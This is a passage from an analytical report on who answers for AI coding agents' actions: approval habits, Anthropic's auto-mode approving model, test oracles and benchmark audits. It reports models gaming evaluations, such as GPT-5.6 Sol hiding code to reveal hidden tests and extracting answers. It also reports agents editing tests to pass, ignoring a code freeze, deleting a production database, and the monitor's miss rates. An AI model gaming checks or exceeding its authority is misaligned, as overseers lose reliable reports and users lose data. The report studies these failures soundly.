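So vendors should answer mainly for mistakes that would be mistakes at almost any company, such as when an agent goes looking for a token in an unrelated file and uses it for a deletion nobody requested. Choosing the wrong number of days isn't that kind of mistake, or at least the vendor can't tell that it is. Vendors should also answer for protections they advertise. Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected," and customers who believe that reasonably take fewer precautions of their own.

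Liability could also raise prices or narrow access. A vendor that expects to pay for deleted databases will add the expected cost to its subscriptions, buy insurance or keep its agent out of production systems. Large customers could absorb a higher price more easily than a small firm like PocketOS, whose founder said after the incident that he would still use AI every day. European Union lawmakers had a similar concern when they exempted non-commercial open-source software to avoid hampering innovation and research.

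The reply is that customers already pay these costs, but unevenly. If, to use invented figures, one company in a thousand loses its database each year at a cost of $50,000, the average cost is $50 per company, whoever bears it. Under the current terms, the company that loses its database bears nearly all of the cost and may not survive. If vendors were liable, every customer would pay about $50 more, and vendors would profit from reducing the number of deletions. The directive's preamble describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. That is a lawmaker's claim, not a finding, and the actual effect on the price of coding agents is unknown.

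If vendors covered every loss, customers might also have less incentive to take precautions, such as keeping their own backups. Reducing compensation when the customer was at fault, as the directive does for individuals, would preserve some of that incentive. PocketOS might then have recovered its losses with a reduction for the exposed token and the stale backup.

Much would then depend on what counts as the customer's fault. If a vendor could avoid paying by showing that the customer had approved the action, it would have a strong reason to make its agent ask for approval as often as possible, even if no one read the requests.

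## Whether a person who approves an agent's action has decided it

When an employee clicks "yes" to a coding agent's request, the company can point to a person who allowed the action. Those who think only people should make management decisions can accept this arrangement only if the click is itself a decision. If the employee approves as a formality, without judging the request, the agent has made the choice. An unread approval is less of a problem under the delegation principle, which requires only that somebody answer for the result. But if the employee who clicked has to answer for it, they may take the blame for something they never considered, which is the moral crumple zone Elish describes.

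### What an approval needs in order to be a decision

Before running the command that deletes duplicate accounts, the agent shows the billing employee a line of database code and waits for approval. Whether the employee then decides to delete a married couple's second account depends on several things besides clicking to approve.

The employee needs to know what the command will do. The code contains the matching rule, but not how many accounts match it or how many of those customers paid last month. The employee also needs time to think, and has little of it if the agent has already asked for approval thirty times since lunch. The decision also requires skills and knowledge that may be hard to find in one person. An engineer can read the code but may not know that couples often hold two subscriptions, while the billing employee may know this but be unable to read the code. Finally, the employee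 needs the power to refuse. Someone whose manager has set a target for using agents can click "no", but may expect trouble for it.

The European Union's AI Act similarly requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it. As Farrag and Saber note, nothing in the Act's classification puts coding agents among those systems, so for most companies the requirement is only a model to follow.

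An approval that meets all these conditions is still a limited decision, because the employee chooses only between this deletion and no deletion, after the agent has passed over the other three remedies. But managers often decide the same way, by signing a proposal that an analyst wrote. It counts as the manager's decision because the manager could have recognised a bad proposal and stopped it. An employee who can't do that has authorised the deletion without judging it. The company may still hold them responsible for approving it, much as a court may hold someone to a contract they signed without reading.

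### How 203 developers approve actions

Wu and colleagues asked developers separate questions about reviewing code and approving actions, to compare the two habits in the same person. In August and September 2026, they recruited current users of coding agents through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a platform for paid research participation. Participants could receive $6.

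The researchers received 583 submissions and kept 203. They first removed 122, including 43 duplicates, 38 incomplete submissions, 27 that failed attention checks and five whose respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. The survey was designed to take 20 to 30 minutes, and they next removed 251 submissions from the social media group that took less than 13. After a manual review they removed seven more, one of which contained an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:". The researchers acknowledge that the screening may have removed some honest answers and kept some fraudulent ones.

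The survey listed seven types of action, including reading secrets, changing production settings and running destructive commands. Of the 203 respondents, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%, compared with 67% among the others, a gap that could easily be chance. Approval without close review was least common for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and most common for access to the internet, outside services and connected tools (36%), which would include sending an email to 40,000 customers.

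Respondents who knew of problems with agents tended to review agents' actions less closely. Of the 147 who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who were not. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents. They couldn't adjust for some other factors, such as workload, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether the awareness or the approval habit came first. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that telling developers about incidents will make them read the requests.

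The 65 respondents who worked on systems that could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed also reported less scrutiny than the others for six of the seven types of action. Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to look less closely at the actions they were still asked to approve, so approval may be weakest for the agents that do the most.

In the survey, 63% of respondents said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, but only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did. Some respondents may not know what their employer's systems record. Where there is no log, nobody can later find the approvals that should be reviewed again.

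Respondents estimated their own habits, and those who want to look careful will understate how often they skip the reading. But approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can be sensible, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit, not a mistake. They didn't ask about "allow" rules, which remove some requests. The sample wasn't random, and 64% of it lived in the United States, so the 61% is not an estimate for developers in general. The survey can show that the same person may review code carefully but not action requests. That result appeared in both recruitment groups when the researchers analysed them separately, while the link with awareness of incidents became less certain. A company whose engineers review code carefully therefore can't assume that they read action requests with the same care.

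Inspecting diffs, which show old and new code side by side or line by line, may help people review an agent's actions more closely. Respondents who inspected them less often approved four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely.

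### Watching an agent instead of approving each step

Usage data don't depend on people's memories. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for about 750. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings, so these users had chosen to stop being asked.

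Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the period from when Claude starts work until it stops. Anthropic explains both trends as a change in how users oversee the agent. A beginner who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong.

Following an agent's work as a whole, and interrupting when necessary, may well be better supervision than approving each command. Someone who approves forty commands one at a time sees each in isolation, and most are harmless. By following the whole task, a person can notice that the agent has started rewriting the refund code when the task was about renewals, even if no single command looks wrong. They also use less of their limited attention on commands that list files. The most common reason for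 interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, as a good supervisor would.

The Decoder, a technology news site, was more sceptical about the same data, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". The increase of four percentage points in interruptions is small compared with the doubling of automatic approval. Not every interruption is oversight, since 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Anthropic, which sells the agent, used Claude to classify these reasons. An agent with more freedom may also make more mistakes that need interrupting, and people who disliked the product had probably left before their 750th session.

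Supervision also seems to decrease as the work gets harder. For agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as tasks involve more steps, and that it can't see any review that happens later in a customer's own systems.

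Interrupting an agent works only if a person can still stop or undo the action. A person watching the agent lengthen the grace period can undo the edit before it goes live. But the deletion of PocketOS's data took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to interrupt it, and a sent email can't be recalled. Such actions need to be checked beforehand, but there may be few of them. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample from other companies' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person asked to approve only those might have time to read the requests. However, the estimate relies on Claude's own classification of the actions, and a small share of actions can still cause most of the damage.

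### What an approval leaves in the record

After a loss, a company would want to know which approvals somebody had thought about. Farrag and Saber looked for documents explaining how to find out. Their collection of 121 documents, 107 of them distinct, covers four tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and GitHub's controls, and includes 18 policy documents from seven vendors. They followed a change through nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running automated checks, review, approval, merging and deployment.

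Vendors' terms commonly make the user responsible for checking what the agent produces, as Treude also found. But Farrag and Saber found no record at any of the nine events showing that the user had done so. The records show that an account performed an action. GitHub's audit log, for instance, records that someone submitted a review, but its documented fields don't include whether the review approved the change or just commented on it. By default, GitHub also holds back automated workflows on the agent's pull requests until someone with the right access clicks a button. Its documentation advises reading the code first, but the workflows run even if the person clicks without reading it.

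There are good reasons to be cautious about this finding. The study is a revised preprint that nobody has peer-reviewed. It had made eight specific claims that something was missing from the documentation, and readers who hadn't made those claims refuted five of them. One of the other three needed qualifying. The claim that no record shows the check took place is also a claim that something is missing. Farrag and Saber advise weighing it against how few of the eight held up, although a further reading of the documents did confirm it. They also studied what vendors publish, and a company could keep its own record of what its reviewers looked at.

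Some evidence from actual projects also suggests this. Farrag and Saber cite Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 pull requests written by agents. Among those merged, 15.4% showed explicit involvement by a reviewer and 5.5% showed no visible interaction. Somebody may have read the others carefully without leaving a trace, but the record doesn't show whether anyone did.

### How a second program approves

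Some vendors now let a program approve code changes. One Cursor product classifies each pull request by risk and approves those within the limit the customer has set, unless an AI reviewer has reported a problem that needs a person. Cursor warns in its documentation that the product does not replace a full code review. According to Farrag and Saber, GitHub announced a similar option for Copilot's code review on 1 September 2026, which is off unless an administrator enables it.

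Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. A careful person would also accept most requests if most were harmless, so this doesn't prove that users were careless. But Anthropic was concerned that people who click "approve" so often stop paying attention, and that some then switch off the requests entirely. In auto mode, a second model approves actions in place of the user.

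Auto mode allows some actions without review, including searching files and editing those inside the project. Other actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside services, go to the second model unless the user has a narrow rule that allows them. That model receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to agree. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material with more reasoning and may then allow the action. The agent is given the reason for a block and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and refers the matter to a person.

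Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic also collected 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go beyond what the user had authorised. The system let through 17% of these, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. An employee had refused each of these actions or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

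In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the project's history, which the user hadn't mentioned. People make the same mistake when they treat one "yes" as covering more than it did. Anthropic says auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

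Auto mode may still catch more dangerous commands than most people do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. According to Willison, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests partway through each session. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%.

Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the testers presumably had less at stake than an engineer protecting their own company's database. But the gap is so wide that these weaknesses would have to be severe to reverse it. The experiment also used obviously dangerous commands, so it tested attention more than judgement. It didn't test whether a person or a program would notice that a harmless-looking change was bad for the business.

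By mid-August 2026, auto mode was the starting mode on several of Anthropic's paid plans, though not for enterprise customers, according to the documentation that Farrag and Saber collected. People now have far fewer chances to decide anything. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Cursor has a similar program for reviewing actions, and reports that only about 7% of chats using it are interrupted at all. That figure measures convenience rather than safety, because it would be just as low if the program missed most risky actions.

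### Who decides when a program approves

Suppose the subscription company's agent works in auto mode. Its attempt to delete duplicate accounts goes to the second model, which should block it. Anthropic instructs that model to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised, and "reduce failed renewals" doesn't mention deleting accounts. The email to 40,000 customers would also go to the second model, unless the administrator's old "allow" rule for test messages lets it through. The longer grace period is an edit to a file inside the project, so the second model never examines it. Somebody may see the edit later in a pull request, but if a program approves pull requests too, it might well classify a one-line change to a number as low risk.

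Auto mode would therefore probably stop the deletion but let a management decision pass. It would be working as designed, since Anthropic built it to stop dangerous and unauthorised actions. It can't determine whether the company can afford two more weeks of credit.

The person who set the level of risk could be said to have decided on the longer grace period, but this argument is more convincing for older, simpler programs. Teams have long used bots that merge a minor update to a software component if all the tests pass. Whoever writes such a rule can tell in advance what it will let through, and has in effect decided all those cases at once. Farrag and Saber point out that Cursor's product instead assesses each change. A manager who sets the limit to "low" has decided to trust that assessment, but may not know that the product could rate extra credit for customers as low risk.

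The vendor has also decided a good deal. Anthropic wrote the fixed part of the second model's instructions and more than twenty default rules about what to block, though customers can change those rules. It chose to add a slower check to the quick one, which cut the share of ordinary actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4% but let through more of the 52 overreaching actions. Every customer who uses auto mode gets that compromise, and a bank might have preferred a different one. Anthropic made these choices without knowing anything about this company's renewals.

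So nobody decided on 21 days, in the sense of considering that number and choosing it. The manager and the vendor each made a general choice that allowed it. The head of billing can still be held responsible for relying on an automatic approver, if she knew what kinds of change it could approve and how often it was wrong.

The record may make it harder to see whether the person who approved an action decided it. According to Farrag and Saber, an automation in Cursor runs under the account of the user who set it up until the team moves it to a shared account. So an approval could appear under the name of an engineer who never saw the change. They found no page on whether GitHub's log would mark the shared account as an AI agent.

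### The "responsibility vacuum"

The same thing can happen when people give every approval themselves. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) separates the formal authority to approve a decision from the capacity to understand it. A person has that capacity if they can work out, in the time available, what went into the decision, what it does and how it could fail. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect and nobody had both the authority and the capacity.

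Romanchuk and Bondar compare how fast agents produce changes with how fast a person can check them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer can properly check six changes an hour and an agent produces four. The engineer can understand each change and fairly answer for it. If the company then runs ten agents, they produce 40 changes an hour, which leaves 90 seconds for each. The engineer still has to approve every change, so they rely on something quicker to read, such as the green tick that shows the tests passed. Romanchuk and Bondar call this "ritual review". They expect the problem to return even if better tools or a second engineer raise the limit, because a company can add agents much more easily than people.

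They also argue that adding more automated tests makes the vacuum worse, because each test gives the engineer another passing result to rely on but no extra time to read the code. Reviewers who work this way for long enough become less familiar with the code, so they would understand less of it even if they tried.

Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data and regard their conclusion as following from their assumptions. Other findings are consistent with it but don't test it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with their agents, and half admitted that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI help found more of the minor problems but no more of the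 serious ones, which suggests that extra signals can draw reviewers' attention to the wrong places.

Two parts of the argument go too far, or at least need evidence. Romanchuk and Bondar claim that beyond some rate, review abruptly stops working as a check. But an engineer with 40 changes to review an hour doesn't have to give each one 90 seconds. They can skim 37 and spend most of the hour on the three that touch payments, if they can tell which three those are. More tests may also produce better software even if reviewers read less of it, because the tests catch faults that a tired reviewer would have missed. Romanchuk and Bondar could accept this, since their complaint is about what the approval means, not the quality of the tests. A company that cares mainly about working software may think the extra tests make up for the reduced review.

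The vacuum differs from Matthias's responsibility gap because people could have understood each change if fewer had arrived at once, whereas nobody could have predicted what the lift in his example would learn. The company created the problem by running more agents than its reviewers could follow while still requiring a signature on every change. It could run fewer agents, or stop asking reviewers to sign off changes they can't follow. Romanchuk and Bondar favour changing the points at which people decide, or making someone responsible for a whole batch of changes or for the system that produces them.

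At the subscription company, the head of billing might then answer for everything the agent does to renewals in a month. She would set its limits and review the totals, and nobody would claim she had approved each edit. This would satisfy the delegation principle, though Weizenbaum's objection would remain unless she made the choices that call for wisdom herself. She would also need a way to check that changes she hasn't read are correct, and most companies would use tests for that.

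## Whether tests and specifications can show that an action is correct

When developers can't easily follow an agent's code, they sometimes take passing tests as evidence that the code is correct, according to research by Dhanorkar and colleagues that Wu and colleagues cite. A test is a small program that runs the software in a chosen situation and compares the result with the expected one. If every test passes, the software gave the expected results in the situations somebody thought to include.

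A company can conclude that an agent's change was right for the business only if three things are true. The code must pass the tests, the tests must capture the specification (the statement of what the software must do), and the specification must capture what the business wanted. A computer can check the first in seconds, but a person usually has to judge the other two.

### Where a test gets its right answers

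A test of a calculator can check that 2 + 2 gives 4, because everybody knows the answer. To test a program that retries card payments, somebody must first decide what should happen if, for example, the bank doesn't reply. Researchers call this the test oracle problem, where an oracle is any procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) sorted 694 publications by the source of the right answers that tests check against. The largest group, 317, relied on a formal specification. Another 245 derived the answers from something else, such as an earlier version of the software or a known relationship between results. For instance, if the subscription company moves every date in a test forward by a week, every retry should also move by a week, and an engineer can check this without knowing which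 days are best. A further 76 looked only for obvious faults such as crashes. The remaining 56 dealt with cases where there is no automatic way to check the answer, which the survey describes as the normal situation in industry. A person then has to judge the results.

An earlier version of a program is a poor oracle for a deliberate change. If the agent raises the grace period from 7 days to 21, comparing the new version with the old one will show the difference, but not whether it was intended.

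Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it never accepts wrong behaviour and complete if it never rejects right behaviour. In general no oracle can be both, and whether behaviour is really right "cannot be known in all but the most trivial cases". *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* concludes that oracles are useful for making decisions but sometimes point to the wrong one.

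### A retry schedule that passes its tests

Suppose the head of billing writes a short specification before the agent changes the retry schedule:

1. If a renewal charge fails, try the card again up to four times over the next seven days.
2. Stop once a charge succeeds, and never take two payments for the same month.
3. If every attempt fails, end the subscription on the seventh day.

An engineer writes two tests with a simulated bank. In the first, the bank refuses the original charge and the first retry but accepts the second. The program passes if it collects one month's payment, stops charging and keeps the subscription active. In the other test, the bank refuses every charge, and the program passes if it makes no more than four retries and ends the subscription on the seventh day.

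The agent looks through past payments and finds that retries succeed most often just after customers are paid. It writes a program that estimates each customer's payday and, if that day falls within the week, retries the card at one minute past midnight. Both tests pass. After the change goes live, fewer renewals fail.

The program also treats a missing reply from the bank as a refusal. Occasionally a real bank takes the money but its reply gets lost. The program then charges the card again, so the customer pays twice, which breaks the second rule. The tests can't reveal this because the simulated bank always replies. An engineer who thought of lost replies could add a test for them, and the agent could then correct the program.

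Even the corrected program can take a subscription fee hours before a customer's rent is due and make the rent payment fail. This breaks no rule, because the specification doesn't restrict when during the week the company may charge. The head of billing probably wanted to keep customers who could afford to pay, and didn't imagine a program that would take the fee from their wages before they could pay rent. More tests of the same specification wouldn't catch the problem. Somebody has to notice that a rule is missing, perhaps after customers complain.

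### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

The engineer wrote only two tests, but experts have also struggled to write tests that accept good code and reject bad code, as the history of the standard benchmarks for coding agents shows.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. It succeeds if two sets of hidden tests pass, one for the problem and one to check that the rest of the software still works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and removing those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions.

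OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many unfair tests had survived this review. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the code that the description didn't ask for. One set of tests would run only if the model had created a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. A retry test that demanded attempts on days 1, 3, 5 and 7 would be unfair in the same way if other days also satisfied the specification. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single mathematical bug, while its tests covered three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

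The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct code makes a problem harder to solve, so problems with such tests were more likely to be chosen. The figure corresponds to about 82 problems, so if the engineers judged those correctly, at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. The true share could be higher, since the audit left out 362 problems. Some of those may have tests that let wrong code pass, and OpenAI's selection would tend to miss them because models would solve them easily.

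Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, which is well below even 16%. One of its reasons was that the projects' maintainers had merged the original fixes. A merge is evidence that the original fix was good, but it doesn't show that the tests would accept a different good fix.

A model can also pass tests because it remembers the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release notes. Memorization matters less for a company's private billing code, which a model has probably never seen.

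OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. These are 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks, so OpenAI's estimate of about 30% applies to the whole public set, although it leaves out any broken tasks the filter didn't flag.

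Some of the SWE-bench Pro tests were too lenient, so a model could pass with an incomplete fix. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often. The pass rates also suggest that models have been passing broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. It may have benefited from lenient tests, guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the answer.

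OpenAI has an interest in blaming its models' failures on bad tests, but it also reported faults that made its models look better, and it retracted its own advice. It says these tests were so often unfair because programmers had written them to check one particular fix, and the benchmarks then used them to judge every possible fix. A company that writes tests from its own specification avoids part of this problem, but it can still leave something out.

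### Whether maintainers would merge code that passes

Engineers check a change for qualities that most tests don't measure, such as whether other people can understand and maintain it. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much difference this makes by having four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 agent-written pull requests. The pull requests covered 95 problems and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main comparison used changes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

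The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them where each change came from. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

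The maintainers rejected some changes because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards, and others because they broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem. The tests had missed both kinds of fault. A company might tolerate ugly code in a temporary script, but not a failure to fix the problem.

The agents were at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt and couldn't respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human programmer normally would. But METR also made acceptance easier by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and newer models may do better.

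METR's findings don't fully agree with those of OpenAI's audit. METR also had maintainers review 31 changes, across 27 problems, that had failed the tests, and found only one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid change. OpenAI reported that unfair tests were common among the problems that were hard for models. But METR's sample was small and not random, and a change can be wrong even when the test that rejects it is unfair.

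The maintainers would have sent back about a third of the human fixes, even though their own projects had once accepted them. They still rated the human fixes, on average, as 90% of the way to an acceptable change, so much of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches. But if experts reviewing real code disagree this often, a company can't rely on one reviewer's approval to settle whether a change is correct when its tests can't.

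### Why projects reject agents' pull requests

A code change can pass every test and still be one that nobody needs. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to open-source projects on GitHub. The projects merged 71% of them, with rates ranging from 43% for Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. They merged documentation changes most often and attempts to fix bugs or improve performance least often.

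The researchers then took a random sample of 600 rejected pull requests across the five agents and looked for the main reason for each rejection. Two of them independently labelled the first 100, revising their categories halfway through until they largely agreed, and then split the remaining 500 equally.

| Main reason for rejection | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Closed without meaningful human review | 228 |
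| Duplicated other work | 142 |
| Failed automatic builds or tests | 99 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Incorrect code | 19 |
| Incomplete code | 15 |
| Other reasons, including licence problems and ignored instructions | 35 |
| No longer accessible | 38 |

Of the 334 pull requests that were reviewed and still accessible, half were duplicates or unwanted features, which tests of the code couldn't have detected. If the subscription company's agent builds a retry system while another team is finishing one, its code may pass every test, but the company will have paid for the same work twice.

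A rejection doesn't reliably show that the agent failed, though. Even the "unwanted feature" group includes a pull request whose reviewer mainly complained that it was too big. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests from more popular projects, all with at least one human comment. The agent had clearly failed in 35.7% of them. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible explanation. In the sample used by *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), 67.9% of rejected pull requests had no clear feedback from a reviewer.

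Merges are just as hard to interpret, because most of the merges that Peralta and colleagues inspected show no sign of how carefully anyone had read the code. A company that judged an agent by the share of its changes that people merge would also be measuring the reviewers' habits.

### Passing a check without doing the task

In the cases so far, the agent made an honest attempt and the tests gave the wrong result. An agent can also exploit the tests themselves. In June 2026, METR (2026) found GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, doing this so often that it couldn't say how capable the model was.

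METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, to get a better result. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

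When METR counted these attempts as failures, as it normally does, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

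METR considers none of these figures robust, partly because its task set contains little work this long. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. But the model's work was the same in all three calculations, and the estimate changed more than twentyfold depending on whether METR counted a passed check as a completed task.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review its post, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result. METR also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so its results can't predict how often an agent would cheat in a billing department.

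Cheating may be easier there, because an agent working on a company's code can often read and edit the tests. Suppose the retry program ends subscriptions on the eighth day and fails its test. The agent can correct the program, or it can change "seven" to "eight" in the test. It could also write a program that recognises the simulated bank and behaves correctly only when connected to it. A careful reviewer could notice the edited test in the pull request, but a reviewer who looks only at the results would see that everything had passed.

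Forbidding all changes to tests isn't practical, because somebody has to update them when the company changes a rule, such as by extending a grace period. The company can instead keep some tests where the agent can't read or alter them, and require a person to approve any change to the others. The harness or the system's permissions should enforce these restrictions, because an agent can ignore a written instruction, as Replit's agent did during SaaStr's code freeze.

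### What a formal proof adds

A formal proof can cover every case that the specification describes, including cases nobody thought to test. The retry program makes at most five charges, counting the original. If the bank can refuse a charge, accept it, or accept it but have its reply lost, there are at most 3⁵ = 243 sequences of events, and a computer could test them all. But replies can also arrive late, and two copies of the program may run at once, which makes the number of possible sequences far too large to test one by one.

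To prove that no customer pays twice for the same renewal, someone first writes the rule as a formula: for every renewal *r* and every possible sequence of events *s*, *payments(r, s)* ≤ 1. An engineer or an agent then writes a step-by-step proof that the program's code satisfies the formula, and a separate program checks each step. If the check succeeds, the formula holds for every sequence within the proof's assumptions.

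Those assumptions can be wrong. The proof might depend on the program giving every attempt at one renewal the same reference number, and on the bank taking payment only once for each number. If the real bank ignores the number, customers can pay twice even though the proof is valid.

A proof is harder to fake than a test result, because the checking program rejects any step that doesn't follow. But an agent could still prove something easier than what the company needed, for example by assuming that a bank's replies never get lost. So a person has to read the formula being proved and the assumptions, even if nobody reads the rest of the proof.

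A proof also doesn't show that the specification is right. An agent could prove that the program that charges people just after midnight on payday follows all three of the head of billing's rules. It can prove that customers keep access for exactly 21 days as easily as it can for 7, and neither proof shows which number the company should choose.

Most companies don't have a specification precise enough for a proof. Barr and colleagues observe that practitioners "do not often write specifications at all, let alone a formal one". Agents may make proofs easier to write, but somebody still has to decide what to prove.

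### Incomplete instructions, and whether asking helps

An agent given an instruction as vague as "reduce failed renewals" may guess the missing details instead of asking for them, as agents tended to do in an experiment on operations work. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built 69 tasks such as deleting old files, reversing a software release and silencing an alert, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, 2,208 in all, varying only how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared or live systems. Differences in behaviour could therefore be traced to the wording.

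The researchers ran five combinations of agent and model, with requests for approval switched off. They had decided in advance what each agent should change and what it must leave alone, and a program compared the system before and after. Depending on the combination, agents changed the wrong thing, did more than necessary, or both in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Vague targets, such as "the old one" when several old ones existed, caused most of the wrong-target errors. Signs that a mistake could damage live systems barely made the agents less likely to act.

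The researchers removed information from nearly all the instructions, so these percentages aren't error rates for ordinary work. The experiment still shows why completing a task is weak evidence that the agent did it correctly. An agent can delete the wrong files with a command that runs successfully, and only someone who knows which files the user meant can tell that it made a mistake.

In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents ask questions before building software. They adapted 100 projects from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, a second AI system that knew the full requirements. The agent then had to build the software without further help, and it succeeded only if the software passed every acceptance test. In a separate run that couldn't affect the software,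 the agent answered questions about what the client wanted.

The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the projects, and the weakest completed 39%. Models that understood the requirements better also tended to build more working software, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two scores. A more capable model may be better at both, so the correlation doesn't show that asking questions caused the success. GPT-6 Astra had helped the researchers extract the requirements from the original conversations, which may have given it an advantage, although two human reviewers checked the tasks for consistency.

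*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates how much clarification could help. If agents received the information they asked for, their success rate would rise by about 15 percentage points when the goal was unclear or missing, and by 8 points when the gap was in the context. For constraints, the limits on how an agent may do the task, the gain was only about 3 points, and compliance remained at 30.1%. This is probably because an agent has little reason to ask about a limit it doesn't know exists. The retry program's author, human or machine, might not think to ask whether the company minds taking money just before the rent is due.

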